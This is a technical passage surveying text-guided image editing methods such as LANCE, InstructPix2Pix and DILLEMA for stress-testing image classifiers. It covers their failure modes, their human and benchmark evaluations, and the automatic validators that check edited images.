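Mokady and colleagues found that the method reconstructed photographs well even with captions taken at random from other images, so a faithful reconstruction is not evidence that the caption fits. The caption matters only when the editing starts, because a word missing from the caption has no attention map. For example, the editor can change the print on a shirt only if the original caption mentions the print. A captioner that leaves something out therefore limits both the editor and the language model that proposes changes.

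Fifty people compared null-text edits with those of three other text-only editors, and preferred the null-text edits 65.1% of the time. One of the others, SDEdit, adds noise to the photograph and removes it again under the new caption. It got 14.5% of the votes and often lost details such as a person's identity. In a separate test, the task was to replace the main object in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with another, and a classifier recognised the new object in 61.1% of null-text edits. That was the best result of the four methods compared, but either the editor or the classifier could be at fault when the new object isn't recognised.

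### A shortcut that skips the optimisation

*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) replaces the optimised embeddings with one that is already available, the embedding of the original caption. The argument starts from a step at which the latent matches the recorded one. The next latent will also match if the guided prediction equals the prediction that DDIM inversion used, which was $\epsilon_C$. Setting $\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_C$ in the guidance formula gives

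$$(w-1)(\epsilon_C - \epsilon_\varnothing) = 0$$

If $w$ isn't 1, the two predictions must be equal, and the simplest way to achieve this is to use the caption in place of the empty text. Guidance then has no effect on the original picture. For an edited caption $C'$, the formula becomes

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_C + w\,(\epsilon_{C'} - \epsilon_C)$$

so guidance exaggerates only the difference between the old caption and the new one. That is close to what a stress test wants, although DDIM inversion's own small errors remain. *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025), the published version of the same work, reports reconstructions that look as good as those of existing methods and a speed-up of more than 30 times.

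### LANCE's settings, and why backgrounds need more freedom

LANCE combines prompt-to-prompt with null-text inversion. It runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 on images of 512 by 512 pixels, with 50 denoising steps and a guidance weight of 7.5. It uses the original cross-attention maps for 80% of the steps.

LANCE also injects maps from the model's self-attention layers, where image locations exchange information with each other instead of with the caption. These maps record which locations belong together, such as the patches of one wall, so they preserve outlines and textures more strictly than the cross-attention maps do. Prabhu and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the fraction of steps that use the original self-attention maps.

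At a fraction of 0.9, the original maps control 45 of the 50 steps. This can work for turning a husky into a schnauzer, because the two have similar outlines. But an edit that moves a hockey puck from a plain room to a busy arena has to add seats, people and boards, and the original maps would force them into the outlines of the room. At a fraction of 0.4, the original maps stop after 20 steps, leaving the model 30 steps to draw new structures. Weather changes also need a small fraction, because snow or fog alters the texture of almost everything in view.

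No single value suits every edit, so LANCE tries 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and uses a CLIP score to decide which results are good enough.

A smaller fraction solves this problem, but because the self-attention maps cover the whole picture, it constrains the editor less on the labelled object as well as on the background. Background edits are therefore more likely to change the object by accident. If a classifier is more sensitive to background edits than to adjective edits, part of the difference may come from the editor.

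The reconstruction control can't rule this out. Prabhu and colleagues passed the photographs through the editor with their captions unchanged. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy was 79.86% both before and after, and the accuracy of the three other classifiers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is good evidence that the inversion works. But when the two captions are identical, so are the two sets of maps, and it makes no difference how long the editor uses the original ones. The control therefore doesn't measure the effects of a smaller fraction. A better control for background edits would be a placebo edit with the same small fraction, such as exchanging one plain room for another.

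### InstructPix2Pix: learning to edit from examples

InstructPix2Pix takes a photograph and an edit instruction such as "make it afternoon". It doesn't need an inversion or a description of the whole picture. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) calls it the first model to learn to edit images from human instructions.

Training an editor to follow instructions requires many examples, each with a picture, an instruction and the correctly edited picture. No such collection existed at the necessary scale, so Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) generated one in *InstructPix2Pix*.

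The training data for InstructPix2Pix, a text-guided editor, began as text alone. People wrote an instruction and an edited caption for each of 700 captions from LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web. After training on these 700 examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 generated 454,445 more. For the caption "photograph of a girl riding a horse", it generated the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and changed "horse" to "dragon" in the caption.

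Stable Diffusion then turned each pair of captions into a pair of pictures, and prompt-to-prompt kept the two alike. As in LANCE, the right amount of map injection varied from edit to edit. So for each pair of captions, Brooks and colleagues generated 100 pairs of pictures, each with a random fraction of shared steps between 0.1 and 0.9, and kept at most four that passed a set of CLIP-based filters.

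Finally, they trained a version of Stable Diffusion on the results. The model receives the original picture through extra input channels and the instruction through the path that normally carries a caption, and it learns to predict the noise in the edited picture. Training took 25.5 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

The model can use the original photograph at every denoising step, so it does not need to find noise that encodes the photograph. The instruction only has to describe the change, because the photograph supplies everything else. An edit takes about nine seconds on an A100.

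### Separate weights for the picture and the instruction

InstructPix2Pix applies guidance to both of its inputs. If $c_I$ is the original picture, $c_T$ the instruction and $\varnothing$ a missing input, each step uses

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[\epsilon(c_I,\varnothing) - \epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,[\epsilon(c_I,c_T) - \epsilon(c_I,\varnothing)]$$

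The first bracket is the change due to the picture, and the second is the further change due to the instruction. To make these comparisons possible, Brooks and colleagues left out only the picture in 5% of training examples, only the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%.

Raising $s_T$ makes the edit stronger, while raising $s_I$ keeps the result closer to the structure of the original. A stronger edit usually resembles the original less. Values of 5 to 10 for $s_T$ and 1 to 1.5 for $s_I$ usually worked best, but Brooks and colleagues found it helpful to adjust both for each example. An automated test would have to either fix the weights and accept some bad edits, or try several values and select the best edit, as LANCE does with its self-attention fraction.

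Each edit starts from random noise, so repeating an instruction gives a different picture each time. A tester can use these repeats to check whether the requested change caused a failure. If a classifier fails on one snowy version of a road but succeeds on nine others, the snow is probably not the cause.

A reconstruction control is harder to make than with LANCE. An empty instruction should tend to produce some plausible edit instead of the original photograph, because the training examples without an instruction still had an edited picture as the target. An explicit instruction to change nothing is no safer, since the training instructions describe changes.

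### What the synthetic examples pass on

InstructPix2Pix learned from generated pictures, so its abilities depend on the systems that made those pictures. Brooks and colleagues report that it has trouble counting objects and following spatial instructions such as "swap their positions". Stable Diffusion and prompt-to-prompt have the same difficulty, so the training set had few good examples of these edits. The model also can't change the viewpoint, and it sometimes edits the wrong object or changes far more than instructed.

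The quality and number of training examples both affect the editor. When the CLIP filter was removed from the data generation, the resulting model produced edited images that were less like their originals. A model trained on fewer examples tended to make only subtle or stylistic changes.

The examples also pass on social stereotypes. Brooks and colleagues illustrate this with the instructions "Make them look like flight attendants" and "Make them look like doctors", whose results reflect correlations between profession and gender. Such an edit would change both clothing and perceived gender, so either could cause a change in the classifier's answer.

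Some unrequested changes are realistic. When InstructPix2Pix added boats to a lake, it also added ripples, and a new city skyline came with its reflection in the water. A person editing the photograph by hand would probably do the same. In a stress test, however, a classifier could respond to the ripples instead of the boats.

Other researchers have tried to confine the edits after training. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* describes FoI, an add-on that uses InstructPix2Pix's own attention to find the region an instruction refers to and concentrates the edit there. This can reduce changes elsewhere, but it depends on finding the right region.

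### Regenerating a picture from its outlines

DILLEMA takes less from the photograph than the other two methods. It uses ControlNet, an add-on that lets a diffusion model follow a map of the desired layout as well as a caption. Baresi and colleagues use a map of edges extracted from the photograph by software. The diffusion model then generates a new picture that follows the edges and the new caption.

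When DILLEMA turns a yellow bird on a twig into a blue one, it keeps the outlines of the bird and the twig but not the original pixels. The model generates the bark, the feathers, the light and the background blur again, guided only by the edges and a short caption. If the caption doesn't say that the background is green, the new background may have another colour. The caption therefore has to describe more of the image in DILLEMA than in LANCE, which may be one reason that Baresi and colleagues prompt the captioner for several sentences.

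Keeping the layout is the main requirement when the labels for each region must still apply after an edit. In a street scene, for example, a car should stay in the same position relative to the road. Edges are well suited to this, but less suited to measuring the effect of a single attribute, such as a bird's colour, because other things also differ between the two pictures.

An edge map also restricts which changes will look natural. Changing a car's colour leaves its outline intact, unlike turning the car into a bicycle. A foggy photograph contains few clear edges to constrain a sunny version of the same street, so the model could place new buildings or vehicles where the fog had been.

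Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers might do worse on the new pictures because they are synthetic. They reply that people could still recognise the labelled objects in nearly all of them. That shows the labels are correct, but a classifier may still respond to artefacts that people ignore. A direct test would be to regenerate each photograph from its edges and its unchanged caption. If the classifier failed on those pictures too, the change to the caption would not be responsible. Baresi and colleagues compare their edited images only with the original photographs, so their error rates combine the effects of the new caption and of regeneration.

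The method takes little compute. DILLEMA made 125,000 pictures, five from each of 25,000 ImageNet photographs, in 96 hours on one A10G, a mid-range data-centre GPU, at about 2.8 seconds per picture.

### Newer instruction editors

Editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image, both from 2025, also work from a picture and an instruction. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey how these editors have developed in *Instruction-based Image Editing*. The changes that matter most for testing classifiers are in how developers make the training examples and how the models process instructions.

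InstructPix2Pix was trained on pairs of pictures that an image model had both generated in full, so small differences could appear anywhere. Many newer training sets confine the difference to one region. To create a training example of object removal, the AnyEdit project uses one model to find the object from its name, another to trace its outline, and Stable Diffusion to fill the outlined area. Step1X uses a vision-language model to identify the object and a more recent image model to fill the area.

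The same procedure produces examples of other edits. Reversing a removal gives an example of adding an object, with the filled picture as the "before" and the original as the "after". Filling the hole with something else gives an example of replacing an object. ImgEdit also softens the edge of the filled region to hide the seam.

Outside that region, the two pictures should be almost identical. An editor trained on such pairs gets direct examples of leaving the rest of a picture alone, which should make unrequested changes less common. But if the software outlines an object badly or leaves traces of it behind, the error becomes part of the training data. Zang and colleagues point out that examples of adding objects depend especially on the quality of the removal. Developers filter the pairs by CLIP score and average pixel difference, which catches many of the worst cases.

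The newer models also process language differently. Some are autoregressive, meaning that they generate a picture one piece at a time, as a language model generates a sentence. The probability of a picture with pieces $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ is then

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Autoregressive editors are better at interpreting instructions. Some editors combine an autoregressive model, for its language ability, with a diffusion model, for its image quality. In a stress test, better interpretation mainly helps with long instructions that name one object among several and list what must not change. InstructPix2Pix was trained mostly on short commands and not on instructions like these.

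Zang and colleagues divide editing into 21 tasks, several of which correspond closely to the changes that LANCE proposes. Their "background change" task requires the editor to preserve the foreground subject precisely, as a label-preserving background edit must. They list weather changes separately, as tone changes. LANCE treats both as background edits, even though a snowstorm, unlike a new location, also changes the object's appearance.

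The list also includes changing the size, position or number of objects and moving the camera. InstructPix2Pix could not handle most of these changes. An editor that can make them would let language-based tests cover some of what ImageNet-E tests with masks. Zang and colleagues place these changes among the advanced tasks meant to test the limits of current models, so a given editor may not make them reliably.

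LANCE audits classifiers with prompt-to-prompt, and DILLEMA does so with ControlNet. The pipelines described earlier that write detailed edit instructions, such as SABRE and that of Sun and colleagues, work with vision-language models instead. LANCE's design does not require its original editor, and Prabhu and colleagues note that other techniques may be equally suitable. Using an instruction editor would require changing the prompt so that the language model produces a command instead of a second caption.

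A company can update the model behind a commercial editor at any time, so a tester who repeats an audit may get different images from the same photographs and instructions. Testers can save the edited images and reuse them to test later classifiers, but new photographs must still go through the editor, which may have changed.

The table compares the methods whose running times are known. The times come from different graphics cards and settings, so the comparison is only rough.

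| Method | Text required | What it holds fixed | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-prompt with null-text inversion (LANCE) | Captions of the original and of the edited image | The inverted noise throughout, and the original attention maps for part of the denoising | About 1 minute on an A100 to invert each photograph, then up to six denoising runs per edit |
| Prompt-to-prompt with negative-prompt inversion | Captions of the original and of the edited image | The inverted noise throughout, and the original attention maps for part of the denoising | More than 30 times faster, according to its developers |
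| InstructPix2Pix | An edit instruction | Nothing strictly; the photograph guides every step, with adjustable weight | About 9 seconds on an A100 |
| ControlNet with edges (DILLEMA) | A caption of the edited image | The outlines, but not colours, textures or original pixels | About 2.8 seconds on an A10G, averaged over the whole run |

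## Where edit instructions fail

A text-guided editor can leave a photograph unchanged, change the wrong part of it, or change more than the instruction specified. Some of these failures hide a classifier's dependence on an attribute, while others make a classifier seem to depend on an attribute it does not use.

Prabhu and colleagues group the most common failures among LANCE's images by what went wrong: the new text doesn't suit the label, the new text has no visual meaning, the image is of poor quality, the edit makes the label false, or the diffusion model adds a stereotype. To interpret a sensitivity score, a tester also needs to know whether each failure raises or lowers it.

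### Edits that don't happen

*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates edited images of rare cases and adds them to a classifier's training data. One edit was supposed to turn a black leather barber chair into a pink fabric one. The editor, a version of ControlNet, made the chair pink, but it still looked like leather.

A classifier that relies on the texture of chairs would probably give the same answer for both pictures, and the test would record that texture doesn't matter. Suppose that a share $q$ of the edited images really shows the requested change. If the classifier's confidence moves by $s$ on average in those images and by $s_0$ in the others, the measured sensitivity is

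$$\overline{\Delta p} = q\,s + (1-q)\,s_0$$

With $s = 0.30$, $s_0 = 0.02$ and half of the edits taking effect ($q = 0.5$), the measured sensitivity is 0.16, about half the true value. Editors are much better at some changes than at others, so an attribute can rank last because the editor couldn't change it. If $q$ were the same for every attribute, the error would matter less because the ranking would still be roughly right.

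### Edits in the wrong place

Xu and colleagues also tried to give a person in a portrait red hair. The editor turned the background reddish and did not change the hair, although the prompt template for these portraits includes the words "not change other previous color". ControlNet preserves outlines but not colours, so it may have done little to restrict the red to the hair.

The portraits came from a test of a classifier that detects lipstick. The edit reddened the background instead of the hair, so if the prediction changes, the tester will wrongly attribute the change to hair colour. If the prediction stays the same, the tester will conclude that hair colour has no effect, although the edited picture doesn't show the person with red hair.

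Chakrabarty, Singh and colleagues (2023) give an older example in *Learning to Follow Object-Centric Image Editing Instructions Faithfully*. When they gave InstructPix2Pix a picture of two houses by the sea and the instruction "Add a lighthouse", it added three lighthouses and removed both houses. The instruction doesn't specify how many lighthouses to add or where to put them, so the editor has to infer both and leave everything else unchanged.

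Chakrabarty and colleagues trace part of the problem to InstructPix2Pix's training examples. Some of the instructions make little sense for their pictures, such as "Make the rocky mountains look like a chessboard", and some of the "after" pictures don't show the requested change. They built better examples by outlining the thing to be changed and regenerating only that area, much as AnyEdit does.

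### The labelled object is redrawn

An editor can make the requested change and also redraw the object that the classifier should recognise. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) shows Qwen-Image-Edit, a recent instruction editor, visibly altering a fox unrelated to the instruction and, in another picture, changing a woman's appearance.

The redrawn fox may still be a fox, so the label remains correct. But its fur, face or outline is now different, and any of these changes could affect the classifier's confidence. A tester who had asked for a new background would attribute the whole effect to the background.

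These accidental effects don't cancel out when the tester averages over many images. If redrawing raises the confidence by 0.1 in one picture and lowers it by 0.1 in another, the average of $\Delta p$ is still 0.1, because the formula takes the absolute value. A classifier that ignores backgrounds would therefore appear sensitive to them. Poor image quality has a similar effect. In one of LANCE's failures, for example, the editor cut off part of a person's limb.

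### The label becomes false

LANCE turned a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar". Staplers don't have space bars, so the edit removed the object the classifier was supposed to find.

If an edit makes the label "space bar" false, a good classifier will stop giving that answer, and the test will count this as an error. A poor classifier that recognises space bars by the desk around them may keep giving it, and the test will count this as robustness. Besides adding noise, false labels can therefore bias the results in favour of classifiers that use shortcuts.

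Other cases are less clear. Another LANCE edit instruction was for a purple howler monkey. This would arguably still be a howler monkey, but none are purple in nature, so a classifier's failure on one is weak evidence of how it will do on real photographs.

### A second attribute changes with the first

LANCE changed "woman" to "middle-aged woman" in the caption of a photograph labelled "miniskirt". The diffusion model made her look older but also subtly changed her clothes, presumably because middle-aged women dress differently in its training pictures. If the classifier's confidence drops, the cause could be her age or her clothes. Because the label names a piece of clothing, the edit may also have weakened the evidence for the label.

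The edited picture can look entirely natural, which makes this kind of failure hard to notice. Prabhu and colleagues found others like it:

- Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's perceived gender and made them muscular.
- Changing "people" to "athletes" also altered perceived race.
- Asking for a "stylish" person sometimes added makeup.

Sometimes the correlation overrides the request. Xu and colleagues report that standard diffusion models often produced a darker-skinned man with black hair when asked for a sad, darker-skinned woman with red hair.

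Edits that change more than the instruction specifies are a particular problem when testing for shortcuts. The editor also learned from photographs, and if the two attributes behind a shortcut often appeared together in those too, it will tend to change both when told to change one. The edits may therefore be least able to separate two attributes when the classifier confuses them.

Outside a classifier test, a change beyond the one requested can be welcome, such as the ripples InstructPix2Pix added around the boats it inserted. But in medical images such a change can be a serious mistake, as when an editor removes a chest drain along with the disease it was treating.

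### What people thought of LANCE's images

Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people from outside the project to judge 50 randomly sampled images edited by LANCE, ten for each type of change. The interface showed each edited image with the original photograph, its label and both captions.

The raters scored each image from 1 to 5 on realism (how hard it was to tell that AI had made it), edit success (whether it showed the requested change) and fidelity (whether all the changes were relevant to the request). They also said whether the original label was still plausible and whether they found anything objectionable. The average scores were 4.2 for realism, 3.7 for edit success and 4.5 for fidelity.

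| Type of change | Realism | Edit success | Label still plausible | Ethical concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 4.2 | 3.8 | 97% | 3% |
| Object | 4.4 | 3.6 | 94% | 1% |
| Adjective | 4.1 | 4.1 | 99% | 5% |
| Domain | 3.9 | 3.7 | 93% | 0% |
| Background | 4.2 | 3.3 | 93% | 0% |
| All | 4.2 | 3.7 | 95% | 2% |

Background edits succeeded least often. Prabhu and colleagues attribute this to the editor sometimes altering the wrong region. The order of the other types is uncertain because there were only ten images of each type, and one or two bad images could account for many of the differences in the table.

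An editor that barely changes the photograph can score 5 for fidelity, because it makes no irrelevant changes, and still score 1 for success. LANCE's scores of 4.5 for fidelity and 3.7 for success suggest that its images more often change too little than too much, at least to the human eye. By the formula above, that would make its sensitivities too low.

Labels that are implausible in 5% of images could account for much of the accuracy drop that LANCE measures. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy was about six percentage points lower on the edited images than on the originals. It gets about 80% of the originals right, so if it failed on every image with a false label, those images alone would lower its accuracy by about four points. That is an upper estimate from a small sample, and some of the labels may have been doubtful before the edit, since ImageNet contains mistakes and the raters were asked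 only about the edited images. But four points is too large to dismiss, and Prabhu and colleagues are probably too confident when they argue that the low incidence of failures largely resolves the problem.

Most of the images with ethical concerns involved stereotypes like those of the lifeguard and the athletes. Prabhu and colleagues then looked through all 781 edited images themselves and excluded eight more. They did not similarly count the other failures, so it isn't known how many of the 781 have a background changed in the wrong place or a redrawn object.

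### Three ways to edit the same pictures

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports much worse results for a different editor. The paper is about finding a classifier's shortcuts with edits and then training the classifier to ignore them. To choose an editor, Alavi compared three methods on 200 images from each of several datasets:

- **Raw:** InstructPix2Pix edits the whole picture.
- **Pasted back:** InstructPix2Pix edits the picture, and software then puts the original object back on top.
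- **Inpainting:** a model outlines the object, and Stable Diffusion repaints only what lies outside the outline.

Three of the datasets allow exact checks. Waterbirds shows birds against land or water, Waterbirds-2S adds watermarks, and UrbanCars shows cars with a background and a second object. With masks of the birds and cars, Alavi could compare their pixels before and after an edit. Separate detectors checked whether the background, watermark or second object had changed as requested.

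Alavi wrote the instructions by hand, and each specified a change to a known shortcut, such as replacing a water background with land. In the table, an edit is "usable" if an automatic validator accepted it, the detectors confirmed the change and the object was intact.

| Dataset | Editor | Requested change made | Object redrawn | Object redrawn, accepted edits only | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
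| Waterbirds-2S | Raw | 29.5% | 75.0% | 38.5% | 8.0% |
| | Pasted back | 31.5% | 0% | 0% | 29.0% |
| | Inpainting | 28.5% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Waterbirds | Raw | 42.0% | 79.0% | 63.7% | 6.0% |
| | Pasted back | 32.0% | 0% | 0% | 29.5% |
| | Inpainting | 50.5% | 0% | 0% | 47.0% |
| UrbanCars | Raw | 29.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 0.5% |
| | Pasted back | 30.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 26.5% |
| | Inpainting | 49.0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0% |

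Raw InstructPix2Pix redrew the object in 75% to 81% of edits. On UrbanCars, only one of its 200 edits was usable. The other two methods protect the object by keeping its original pixels, which almost eliminated the redrawing, as expected.

Protection did not make the editors better at carrying out the request. Inpainting, the best method, made the requested change in only about half of the Waterbirds and UrbanCars images. Success depended heavily on the attribute. Inpainting replaced the background in 48% to 79% of cases and the second object in 18% to 27%, while none of the three editors added or removed a watermark in more than 9%.

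These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking of shortcuts. Suppose a classifier depends equally on backgrounds and watermarks, and failed edits leave its confidence unchanged. With inpainting, it would appear at least five times as sensitive to backgrounds as to watermarks. Even a classifier that depends much more on watermarks could appear to depend more on backgrounds.

Methods that protect the object also have limits. Alavi notes that inpainting can't make changes to the whole image, such as lighting or weather, and for those used InstructPix2Pix and then pasted the object back. This keeps the object intact, but may leave a bird lit by the midday sun in a scene at dusk. Software must also be able to outline the object, which is easier for a bird than for a typewriter's space bar, and impossible if the label describes a whole scene.

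Protecting the labelled object also does not separate the other attributes from each other. In UrbanCars, the second object is part of the background, so repainting the background usually removes or replaces it. In a larger run with the chosen editor, about 70% of accepted UrbanCars edits changed the second object, whether or not the instruction mentioned it.

Alavi's placebo edit makes it possible to correct for this by repainting the same region from a description of what is already there. On UrbanCars, the placebo changed the second object in about 68% of images, almost as often as the real edits did, so those changes are unlikely to explain why a classifier reacts more strongly to a real edit. If the classifier reacts equally to both, the new background probably isn't the reason.

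In the same run, the editor altered the labelled object in only one of 6,922 accepted edits across the three datasets. But the detectors found a changed background in just 14% to 43% of accepted edits. The real success rate is higher, because some instructions asked for other changes, such as adding a sailboat. Still, the numbers support Alavi's conclusion that the remaining problem is edits that don't happen.

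### Why the two studies disagree

LANCE's raters found few irrelevant changes, but Alavi's pixel check showed that InstructPix2Pix redrew an object in most of its edits. The results differ for at least four reasons.

The editors differ. LANCE's attention maps hold the object's shape in place, while InstructPix2Pix is free to redraw the whole photograph.

The images had also been filtered to different degrees. LANCE's raters saw only images that had passed its automatic checks, while Alavi's rates of 75% to 81% include every edit. Filtering explains only part of the difference, because 39% to 81% of the raw edits that Alavi's validator accepted still had a redrawn object.

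Alavi's and LANCE's edit requests weren't equally hard. Alavi asked mainly for new backgrounds, watermarks and second objects. Background edits made up only a fifth of LANCE's sample, which also included adjective changes, the type its raters most often judged successful.

Finally, a person may not notice or mind a change that a pixel check detects, such as when an editor replaces a sparrow with a slightly different one. Alavi's own results suggest that this difference matters a lot. A second automatic check, which judged whether the bird or car still looked like the same one, flagged only 43% to 56% of the raw edits in which the pixel check had found a redrawn object. The second check makes mistakes, so the true share of visibly different objects could be higher or lower.

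Nobody has run Alavi's pixel check on LANCE's images or shown Alavi's images to LANCE's raters, so how much each reason contributes is unknown. A classifier test needs both kinds of evidence because, as with DILLEMA's images, human judgement can confirm the label but not that the requested change caused an error.

### What newer editors still get wrong

LANCE's editor and InstructPix2Pix both date from 2022 and 2023, and editors have improved since. Benchmarks give some idea of which requests remain difficult.

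Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs*, had 20 experienced raters judge 5,120 images that ten editors made from 512 photographs. The raters scored visual quality, how well the result followed the request, and how well it preserved the rest of the photograph. Scores were lowest for following the request, especially when the request was to change the setting or a person's emotion. Changes of action were also difficult. Adding, removing or replacing an object gave more consistent results.

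This agrees with LANCE's human study, where background edits had the lowest success. It is also a problem for classifier tests, because backgrounds are among the most commonly suspected shortcuts. Although the ten-editor study is recent, its editors include InstructPix2Pix and others of that generation, so its evidence is about older systems.

One of those editors, CDS, preserved the original very well but often failed to follow the request. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because it makes only small changes. In a classifier test, such an editor would produce clean-looking pairs and low sensitivities.

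The evidence on more recent editors consists mostly of individual failures:

- Qwen-Image-Edit, which altered the fox, also changes the viewpoint of some pictures considerably, according to *Rethinking Where to Edit*. A new viewpoint alters every object in the scene.
- *Agent Banana* (2026) describes a request to change a small blue cooler to sea-foam green. Several editors changed the cooler's shape or position, lowered the resolution of the picture, or failed to change the colour.
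- *ACEdit* (2026) tested editors on ten edits in a row. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the fewest unrequested changes, its base model scored 3.03 after the tenth edit, and *ACEdit*'s improved version scored 3.85.

The cooler is a worrying case because changing the colour of one object is about the simplest attribute edit there is. Given the results for repeated edits, testers who want to combine changes, such as a red car and then snow, are safer making each combination directly from the original photograph than editing an already edited image.

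### Whether benchmarks measure what a classifier test needs

A tester needs to know how often an editor makes the requested change and how often it does so without affecting the evidence for the label. Benchmark scores don't directly measure either rate.

Some scores are only relative. Gao and colleagues convert each rating $m$ into

$$z' = \frac{100\,(z+3)}{6}, \qquad z = \frac{m-\mu}{\sigma}$$

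where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's scores. This corrects for strict and lenient raters, but an image that a rater considers average gets 50 whether the average is good or terrible. The scores can show that new settings are harder than new objects. They can't supply the value of $q$, the share of edits that take effect. *GEditBench v2* (2026) asks an automatic judge which of two edited images better preserves the original, and the winner may still contain a redrawn object.

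Other scores mix up incomplete edits and unrequested changes, which a tester needs to separate. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Preservation and Modification*, found that common measures computed over the whole image can favour edits that change far too little or far too much. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) comes closer to what a tester needs by using a checklist for each request, with some items for the requested changes and others for what should stay the same. If the request is to turn a pair of boots and an ornament into silver metal, an editor that changes only the boots fails an item for the requested changes.

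Even a good checklist is based only on the request and the original picture, not the classification label. *GEditBench v2* also instructs its judge to ignore the area that the request is about. In the typewriter example, that area contains the space bar. An editor could replace the typewriter with a convincing stapler, leave the desk untouched and receive a full score for preservation, even though the edited image would no longer be a valid test of the classifier.

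Measuring pixels runs into the same difficulty, but a tester can adapt it. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) outlines the object that should change and averages the pixel differences everywhere else. For a background edit, a tester needs the reverse, the average difference within the labelled object. If $M$ is the set of pixels that belong to that object, this is

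$$d = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} |x'_i - x_i|$$

where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ before and after the edit. A high $d$ warns that the object was redrawn or moved. It is less useful for weather or lighting, which should alter the object's pixels, and it can't show whether the background changed as requested.

For these reasons, an editor's rank on a benchmark is a poor guide to whether it suits a particular test. Alavi's comparison is a better example to follow. It used only 200 images per dataset, but it used the kind of images and the attributes to be tested, and it counted failures separately for each attribute. The exact checks depended on datasets with known masks and backgrounds, so for ordinary photographs a tester would have to inspect a sample by hand. The tester could start with the attributes for which the classifier appears most robust, since failed edits alone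 can produce that result.

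## Automatic checks on edited images and their errors

A person can inspect a few dozen edited images, but a pipeline may produce thousands, so most pipelines include a validator that automatically accepts or rejects each one. LANCE's validator compares CLIP embeddings, and others use a vision-language model to answer questions about the image. Validators accept some bad edits and reject some good ones, and both errors distort the classifier's measured sensitivity.

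### CLIP directional similarity

LANCE's main check is whether the image changed in the same direction as the caption. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the original and edited images, $c$ and $c'$ their captions, and $E_I$ and $E_T$ CLIP's image and text encoders. The directional similarity is

$$s = \cos\big(E_I(x') - E_I(x),\; E_T(c') - E_T(c)\big)$$

A negative score means that the image moved away from the new caption.

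The two captions are mostly the same, so a photograph of huskies pulling a sled already fits "schnauzers pulling a sled" fairly well. Comparing the edited image with the new caption alone could therefore give a good score even if the dogs hadn't changed. Subtracting the embeddings removes much of what the two scenes share and leaves mainly the change of breed.

Prabhu and colleagues list thresholds of 0.2 for directional similarity, 0.2 for the similarity between image and text, and 0.7 for the similarity between the original and edited images. The last threshold rules out edits that replace the whole picture. The edited image must also be closer to the new caption than to the old one.

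The paper's equation for the directional score conflicts with its algorithm. The equation defines the score as one minus the cosine, which is low for a good edit, but the algorithm keeps images whose score is above the threshold. If implemented as written, LANCE would keep every image with a cosine below 0.8, including those the edit moved away from the new caption, and discard only the best ones.

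LANCE more likely uses the plain cosine. The paper credits its thresholds to InstructPix2Pix, which filters by the plain cosine, and Prabhu and colleagues say their released code borrows techniques from InstructPix2Pix. Anyone rebuilding LANCE from the paper should correct the equation first.

### What the directional score misses

A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, so the two changes can be nearly at right angles. Suppose an edit moves the image's embedding by $a$ in the direction of the caption change and by $b$ in unrelated directions. Then

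$$s = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

and $s$ stays above 0.2 as long as $b$ is less than about 4.9 times $a$. An editor can therefore redraw the fox as well as the background, and the result can still pass. The image-similarity threshold limits the total change, but doesn't distinguish the background from the labelled object. It may also work against good background edits, since replacing a whole scene changes the picture more than a failed attempt does.

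The score also does not measure the size of the change, so a faint pink tint on a barber chair could score as high as a completely pink chair.

If the editor changes a second attribute, the score may even go up. When LANCE made the woman in the miniskirt middle-aged, her clothes changed too. If CLIP associates "middle-aged" with certain clothes, the new outfit would make the image match the new caption more closely. The check is therefore least useful for attributes that usually occur together.

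Nor does the formula contain the class label, so turning the typewriter into a stapler could earn a high score.

LANCE also tries six settings of the editor for each edit, which gives a bad edit six chances to pass. If it had a 10% chance of passing at each setting, independently, it would have a 47% chance of passing at least once. The real figure is lower because the six images come from the same photograph and captions, so they aren't independent, but trying more settings still lets more bad edits through.

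Newer CLIP-based scores address some of these problems. *Preserve or Modify* (2025) criticises directional similarity for judging every image against the same standard, the difference between the two texts. Its score, AugCLIP, adjusts the standard to each image and can give more weight to preserving the original. *EditCLIP* (2025) computes a single embedding for the original and edited images together, compares it with the edit instruction, and reports closer agreement with human judgements than existing CLIP-based scores achieve. But people rating an edit's quality aren't necessarily checking whether it leaves the evidence for a class label intact.

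*Instruct-CLIP* (Chen, Sra and Sen, 2025) refines the edit instructions in training data. A tester could do the same for test images. If an editor reddens the background instead of the hair, the image pair can still be used to test background colour once its description is corrected.

### Asking a vision-language model

A validator can instead show the original and edited images to a vision-language model and ask about them. Alavi asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the main object and its class were unchanged, and whether the editor had made the requested change. An edit had to pass both checks.

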